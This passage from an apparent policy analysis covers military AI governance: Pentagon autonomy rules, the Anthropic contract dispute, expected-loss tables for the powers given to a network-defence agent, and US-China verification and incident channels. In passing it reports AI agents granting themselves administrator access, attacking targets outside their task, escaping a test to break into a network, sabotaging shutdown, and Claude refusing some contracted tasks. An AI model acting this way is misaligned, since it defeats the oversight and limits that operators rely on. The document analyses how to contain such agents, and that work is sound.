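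The deputy secretary can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need". After the 2023 update, Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon had earlier said it had not yet required any weapon to go through the review, though later statements were less clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only policy and doctrine keep them semi-autonomous. A policy change could therefore make them autonomous overnight, with no new engineering and perhaps no new tests. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed systems, so it doesn't cover many AI agents.

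In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for faster adoption of AI, but also for thorough testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military innovation who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version.

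Horowitz is right that soldiers don't want weapons that fail, but this doesn't guarantee good monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that officials on six projects had identified risks in using their system in the field. Officials on four said their system's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But the three "don't know" answers are worrying, because the Hugging Face attack showed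 how much damage agents can do when nobody is watching.

The principles and the directive are both department policy, so a defense secretary can change them. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put review and verification of autonomous weapons into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

A memo on weapons against drones shows a better way to save time. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth wanted to shorten the Department of War's slow approvals. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk. They can give temporary approval when tests show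 a low or manageable danger, and they don't repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. These rules account for the risk of waiting but keep the tests. However, officials must explain a refusal in writing, and the announcement mentions no such duty for approvals, so approval may become the easier choice.

### What is known about China

Outsiders know much less about Chinese military practice, and much of the public information comes from China's rivals. The Cipher Brief reported that China is deploying autonomous drones quickly, building swarms into its military doctrine and drawing civilian AI companies into military modernisation. It also cited an American think tank's finding that DeepSeek's models have a role in modernising military healthcare, which is very different from choosing targets.

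Trump's memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, but gives no evidence. Fast deployment doesn't show how much testing was done. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but how much authority Chinese forces give agents over other decisions is still unclear. The possibility that China tests less is therefore a weak reason for the United States to test less too. Badly tested Chinese agents might fail in battle, or cause an accident that draws in American forces.

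### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who decides what a military AI system may do. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, and Anthropic refused to give up its two limits.

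On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that buying from Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. In an April order, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, traced that decision to a refusal by Anthropic. So the dispute began over contract terms, not because anyone had found a hidden fault in Claude. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

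The department argued that commanders must be able to rely on their systems, and that a private company has no place in the chain of command. In September the same court ruled for the department by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". Claude had already refused some tasks, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation.

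Amodei had argued in February that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. In court, Anthropic said that the law required malice, which Hegseth had not found. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

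In August, a California court had ruled for Anthropic under a narrower law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the September case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree.

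The department feared that a weapon would fail to fire when needed, while Anthropic feared that one would attack when it shouldn't. Which mistake is worse depends on the weapon. A ship can sink if its missile defence system doesn't fire, and a drone that picks the wrong target can kill civilians. The department argues, with good reason, that a supplier should not be able to change a weapon without the department's knowledge, and Trump's June memorandum now forbids this. But both parties know the limits written into a contract, so the department could buy another model for the uses the contract rules out. That becomes harder when contractors build one model into many larger systems, because the model could then refuse a task where nobody expected it to.

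### Fielding an agent that defends a network

An agent that protects a military network could cut off an infected laptop, lock accounts, disconnect a whole base or attack the server that an intrusion came from. An official should decide separately whether to grant each of these powers. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) similarly recommends levels of approval that depend on the risk, along with independent review and audit logs.

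Suppose nine out of ten of the agent's alarms are real. A human review takes 20 minutes, prevents four-fifths of the mistaken actions and never blocks a correct one. If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is a tenth of the harm from a mistake. If it waits, the expected loss is

0.9 × harm from the delay + 0.02 × harm from a mistake.

The table uses made-up figures, with one unit equal to an hour of one officer's work.

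| Action | Harm from a mistake | Harm from a 20-minute delay | Expected loss if the agent acts at once | Expected loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off one laptop | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Lock all accounts at a headquarters | 50 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Disconnect an air base | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 130 |
| Attack the apparent source | 100,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 2,018 |

The agent should cut off laptops and lock accounts without asking, but wait for approval before it disconnects the air base. It should have no power to counterattack, because the server it would target may belong to a hospital or a neutral country whose machines the intruder has hijacked. Even with review, the expected loss from allowing counterattacks is about 2,000, compared with 18 if the agent only blocks the hostile traffic.

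Making an action reversible can change whether an agent should take it before a person reviews it. If the air base reconnects automatically after 30 minutes unless a person extends the disconnection, the loss from a mistake might be 200 instead of 2,000. The expected loss from acting at once then drops to 20, compared with 94 for waiting, so the agent should act first and let the reviewer decide whether to extend the disconnection. This applies Danzig's advice to design for recovery.

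The quality of the review matters too. If tired reviewers prevent only 30% of mistakes, waiting to disconnect the air base has an expected loss of 230, compared with 200 for acting at once. The review has then become nearly useless, and the department should improve it or take the power away from the agent, not trust the agent more. Reviewing fewer cases would help. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 200 alarms a day takes almost 67 hours, while reviewing only the five most serious takes less than two.

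The department also has to decide how long to test the agent before using it. Suppose that during six weeks of tests, three serious intrusions would succeed that the agent could have stopped, each causing a loss of 100. There is a 5% chance that the agent has a fault that would disconnect every base in a crisis, causing a loss of 10,000, and the tests would find four-fifths of such faults. Testing would then prevent an expected loss of 400 and allow a loss of 300, so the department should test first. In a war with twice as many intrusions, the loss during testing would be 600, and the department should field the agent immediately if those were the only options.

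But it could start with an agent that can only cut off laptops. If this stops half the intrusions, the loss from waiting six weeks for the agent's other powers is 300 even in wartime, so testing is worthwhile again. An urgent need is therefore a good reason to field part of a system early, but not necessarily all of it.

This works only if the agent can't give itself the missing powers, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator access in July. Equipment outside the agent's control has to enforce the limits, and the logs have to be stored where the agent can't alter them. A person also needs to check the agent's repairs. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September the Pentagon has required a person to approve AI-generated changes to security-critical software. The agent could isolate an infected machine in seconds and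 leave its proposed repair for an engineer to approve.

### Logistics, cyber operations and nuclear command

An agent that orders spare parts or plans truck routes can usually have more freedom. Most mistakes waste money or time, and people have hours or days to correct them. The department could let it place small orders and have an officer approve large ones each evening. Ammunition and fuel need stricter limits, because troops at the front may run out before anyone can correct a mistake. A rival might also mistake a sudden movement of supplies towards its border for preparations to attack, even if the agent moved them only to shorten future deliveries.

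Offensive cyber operations need much tighter control than network defence. The agent works on systems its owner doesn't fully understand, and its mistakes can spread to countries outside the conflict. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, spread worldwide and caused billions of dollars in damage. Planners often prepare such operations for weeks, so they normally have time to approve each target. They may lose a temporary way into the enemy's network while they wait, but that risk rarely justifies letting an agent choose its own targets, especially after GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in simulation.

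Human review may be too slow to stop a flash war between automated systems. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, while battlefields have no such circuit breaker. A government can at least build circuit breakers into its own systems. For example, an agent might have to stop after affecting ten machines, regardless of its confidence in the next action. An enemy could exploit that pause, so the limit suits attacks better than urgent defence.

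Nuclear command has the least time for review, since an intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes, but that doesn't justify giving an agent authority to launch. If a country's submarines would survive a first strike, it can retaliate hours later, so waiting for better information barely weakens its deterrent. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and can't be reversed. Even a system with a one-in-a-million chance of a false launch each day would have about a 1.1% chance of at least one over 30 years. Nobody could show through testing that a system was that safe, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test it on.

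People can also be better safeguards than Danzig suggests. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov's reason for doubt didn't come from the computer, and an operator who sees only an AI system's conclusion would have no such independent reason.

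In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep people in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Informing matters as much as executing, because if an agent combines the radar and satellite reports and leaves out one that conflicts with the rest, the president may decide freely but on false information. An agent could help compare the reports, but officers need to see each one separately. An agent could also order spare parts for a missile base under the ordinary logistics rules, provided it has no connection to the command network.

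## Agreeing on limits with a rival and checking them

A government can keep AI agents out of its nuclear command network on its own, but to slow AI development for more than a few months, it probably needs its rival to slow down too, and it has to know whether the rival has done so. The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development and no tested way to check one. So far they have agreed to talk about the risks and to warn each other about serious incidents.

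### What an agreement has to do

The two sides first have to define what they are limiting. They could hardly check a ban on superintelligence, because nobody can measure how close a model is to it. A limit on the number of advanced chips used to develop new models is easier to check, but it only roughly tracks the danger. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given model each year, a limit that just blocks the model today will allow it next year with half the chips to spare. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that such thresholds are always imperfect and want states to renegotiate them regularly.

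Inspectors also have to find a breach before it brings a decisive gain. Suppose both sides agree to develop AI at half speed, and one secretly carries on at full speed. That side needs a year to get six months further ahead. If inspectors take five months to notice and the other government takes three to respond, the response comes in time. But if AI is speeding up research and the secret project runs at four times the old full speed, it gets six months further ahead in less than two months. An agreement is therefore easier to police if it starts before AI does most AI research.

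To deter cheating, an agreement must make a state expect to lose more than it gains from a breach. Suppose a state gains 20 from an undetected breach and loses 30 if it is caught. It can then expect to gain from cheating if the chance of detection is below 40%. If inspectors have a 10% chance of spotting the breach each month, the total chance of detection passes 40% in the fifth month. Inspections would therefore deter a breach that takes six months to yield its benefit, but not one that takes three.

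The penalty also has to be believable. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out that other countries knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank.

Finally, the checks must not reveal what each side needs to protect. An inspector who can read a company's training code can copy it. American companies have more to lose from that, because they are ahead. China might worry more about listing its data centres, since a saboteur could also use the list to find targets.

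### Inspecting data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and analysts already use them to estimate how much computing power a site has.

Under most proposals, each country would declare its large sites and how many chips they hold, and inspectors would check the declaration. Neither the United States nor China lets the other inspect its sites. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic are the closest thing to such inspections, but the company invited them, and a foreign government's inspectors would meet far more suspicion.

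A state could cheat by spreading its chips over many small sites, or by putting them on a military base with its own power supply. Splitting a training run across sites slows it down, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data. Reinforcement learning slows down less, because separate groups of machines can generate attempts at a task and send back only the results.

A state could also use a declared site for something it hasn't declared. An electricity meter can't reliably show whether chips are serving customers or training the next model, especially since much of a reinforcement learning run consists of generating answers, as serving customers does. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The owner would later hand over records of the training run, and inspectors would repeat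 small parts of it to check whether the snapshots matched. This could expose a false declaration without inspectors watching the whole run. But they would need a secure place to repeat the work, where they could not copy the model, and they would have to account for nearly all the chips, because they could not check snapshots from chips hidden from them.

### Tracking chips

Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there and track where they go. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and large data centres.

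The only checks at present are national export controls and the sellers' own records, and chips get past both. Dodge and Hochberg cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading manufacturers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Chinese company can also rent restricted chips in another country without buying any. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November 2026 to stop such rentals, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

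A trusted server could help verify a chip's location by sending it a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 400 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. In 2025, American legislators proposed requiring location checks on exported chips. Such a check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and lets another device answer in its place, and it doesn't show who is renting the chip or what it is running.

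Even if the registry accounts for 95% of four million chips, the missing 200,000 could fill two very large data centres. China's own chips are a bigger problem, because American export records don't cover them. The more China relies on its own factories, the more an agreement would depend on inspectors getting into Chinese plants.

### Chips that report or enforce limits

Aarne and Petrie propose building the checks into the hardware. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a second processor to each AI chip. This guarantee processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or bind it to rules for future use. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both and disable the device if anyone tried to open it. States that joined an agreement could use the hardware only to report what chips did, or also to block forbidden work, under rules they would update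 together.

Some parts of a flexHEG already exist. Companies sell security modules and tamper-resistant hardware, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan publish designs that anyone can examine. But a complete flexHEG that rival governments would trust is still only a proposal. Existing commercial products may not be secure enough, because chip makers hurry to release new chips and face much weaker attackers than a national intelligence service.

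A rival would also suspect a hidden weakness in any design that wasn't its own. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The two sides could design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could make its own guarantee processor to a shared specification, with both installed in every device. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither side could use a secret weakness in its own processor. Duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of a chip's price. Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, because it would have good reason to make them strong.

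States would then have to watch the factories. Under the proposal, representatives of each bloc would be on site, chips would go to randomly chosen testing facilities, and inspectors would examine about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If a cheat slips n compromised devices into production and inspectors sample a share p of the output, the chance that they pick at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

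That assumes inspectors recognise every compromised device they examine. If they recognise only half, p is effectively halved:

| Compromised devices | Chance of detection if inspectors recognise all of them | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

Training a leading model in secret takes many chips, so sampling would probably expose an attempt to do it with compromised devices. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief may need to compromise only one device to get a finished model's weights out, so sampling would do almost nothing to stop that theft. They therefore propose several other layers of protection, including random delivery, so that a buyer can't be sure of getting the devices it has tampered with.

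States could still use older chips to evade the system. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the hardware, chips without it would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But those chips could still train any model they can train today, so states would have to register and monitor them too. Aarne and Petrie think that a basic version of the hardware could spread fairly quickly but that high assurance would take longer. An agreement in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on declarations, inspections and spies.

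### Intelligence

Intelligence agencies can collect information without the rival's consent by photographing sites, intercepting messages and recruiting people who work on its projects. Aarne and Petrie expect these agencies to search for violations and report what they find to an international body, as they already do with nuclear weapons technology.

Satellites have caught treaty violations before. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989. The delay did little harm, because the radar took years to build and never went into operation, but a secret AI project could finish in months.

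Intelligence agencies may also hesitate to reveal what they know, because the evidence could expose a spy or an intercepted line. Spying on AI companies is also hard to distinguish from theft. Cold War treaties protected the satellites that each side used to check on the other. Rival governments could agree to protect satellites again, but neither would let the other hack into its companies to count their chips, because the same access might let it steal the models.

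### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the American account of the agreement mentioned improving the safety of advanced systems, while the Chinese account only listed AI alongside other subjects for cooperation, such as counternarcotics.

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, and the United States treated them as a way to manage security risks. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI,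 and the Chinese objected to chip controls.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is still the clearest limit the two countries have stated, but neither probably had to change its plans to meet it, and it included no way to check compliance. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

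Alarm in Washington and Beijing over Claude Mythos's hacking ability led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

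On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials can speak for their leaders, but they would need technical staff to judge an incident.

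After Xi visited Washington a few days later, both governments published nearly identical commitments. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised another exchange by November, while China used "AI" and promised one in November. Neither text limits what anyone may build. Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

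By mid-November the channel was still not working, and the governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Bessent had said on 10 November he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

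Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rules on renting chips abroad. In the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The White House had not published an account by the next day, when Trump announced the "joint guardrails". He said the problem with superintelligence is that "it may be too super", but did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

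Bessent later told CNBC the presidents had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. Taken literally, it could rule out an agent that isolates an infected laptop on a military network without human involvement, which is probably not what either president meant.

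There appears to be no public account of a separate dialogue session in November. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Working through an incident notice

The incident channel is the two countries' most concrete agreement, though they haven't published its rules. Take again the American company's agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a supplier of the Chinese navy.

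The governments first have to decide whether this calls for a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would let the American government stay silent about the naval supplier because nothing had broken, even though China could easily mistake this kind of break-in for espionage. Triolo's threshold would cover the break-in and produce more notices overall, but probably not too many if it excluded failed attempts. If a tenth of the 100 or so organisations that OpenAI has notified about its agents had been in China, there would have been about ten notices.

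The company would normally be the first to know about a serious incident. Triolo says both governments would need rules requiring large AI companies to report such incidents at home before the governments could warn each other. For example, a company might have 24 hours to tell an American agency, whose technical staff would have another 12 to check the report and call their Chinese counterparts. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks the warning should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an AI agent has touched nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

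These deadlines start only when the company notices an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only a week after it ended, so under the same rules a foreign government would have heard a day or two after that. Better monitoring inside companies would therefore speed up warnings more than a faster telephone line would.

The American officials would also have to decide how much to reveal:

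| Part of the notice | Why Chinese investigators need it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Times and network addresses | They can match the traffic to the escaped agent | Very little |
| Systems the agent entered | They can isolate the right machines | That the company may hold data from a naval supplier |
| How the agent got in | They can close the hole | A flaw that may also exist in American networks |
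| The agent's task and records | They can judge whether it was an accident | What the model can do and how the company tests it |
| Whether copies are still running | They know whether to expect more | How well the company controls its agents |

The agency could send the times, addresses and affected systems immediately and describe the flaw after American networks were patched. It could also send a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's full records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If it later showed the records to Chinese experts, they could check that nobody had edited them since the notice. The fingerprint can't prove that the records were genuine to begin with, so a government could still disguise an attack as an accident.

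China would face the same decisions if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American network, but many Chinese models are open-weight. If a criminal in a third country downloads one and loses control of it, the developer may not know about the incident. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the talks must settle.

Either country could also suspend the channel when it is most needed. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and contact stayed limited even after the two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). An agreement could commit both sides to keep their technical staff in contact when political talks stop. China might suspend that contact too, but it would then lose warnings about agents in its own networks.

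### Would limits bind only the United States?

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any arms control on AI. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. They also argue that China, being behind, would gain if other countries slowed down while it secretly sped up. They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change for an inspector to find. They recommend denying China chips, manufacturing tools and talent, and developing AI as quickly as possible.

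Breaches are easier to find in the United States than in China. American journalists, courts and former employees have publicly exposed AI companies' failures, and a Chinese engineer who did the same would take a much greater risk. An agreement that relied on each government to police its own companies would therefore favour China.

American law doesn't yet limit how fast the companies develop AI. The White House accord is voluntary, so Congress would have to pass a law to make any limit binding. Chinese officials also have doubts about American compliance. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that they had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

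Who gains also depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries must stop at a fixed level of capability, China reaches that level six months after the United States and the lead disappears. If both must develop at half speed, China needs 12 months to reach the current American level, so the lead doubles in time. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is strong against a capability ceiling but much weaker against a limit on pace, if inspectors can check that pace.

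Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification conflicts with their own strategy. They claim that computing power does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet they want to restrict China's access to it for five to ten years. To do that, American officials would have to know where the chips go and who uses them. Treaty inspectors would need much of the same information, though they would also have to see the chips that China makes for itself. Dodge and Hochberg admit that nobody enforces the present controls rigorously, which weakens both approaches.

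Arms control between rivals has a mixed record. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. The treaty achieved a great deal before it failed, and the United States could leave when it did. But missiles are much easier to count than training runs, and a state that discovers late that its rival has broken an AI agreement may not be able to catch up.

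The biggest gap in their case is the danger from AI itself. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that, in layman's terms, AI is developing "a mind of its own", but going as fast as possible would give people less time to correct such behaviour.

Others want to cooperate on safety without ending the competition. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes this case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, also supports talks in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

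An incident channel fits that view because it doesn't require either side to slow down. If China ignores it, the United States loses little beyond the information in its own notices. Officials could next exchange lists of large data centres and compare them with satellite images, which would give each side some evidence of the other's honesty before it accepted a limit. A limit on the pace of development would be much riskier. The United States should not accept one that lasts long enough for China to catch up by cheating, unless China lets inspectors count the chips made in Chinese factories.
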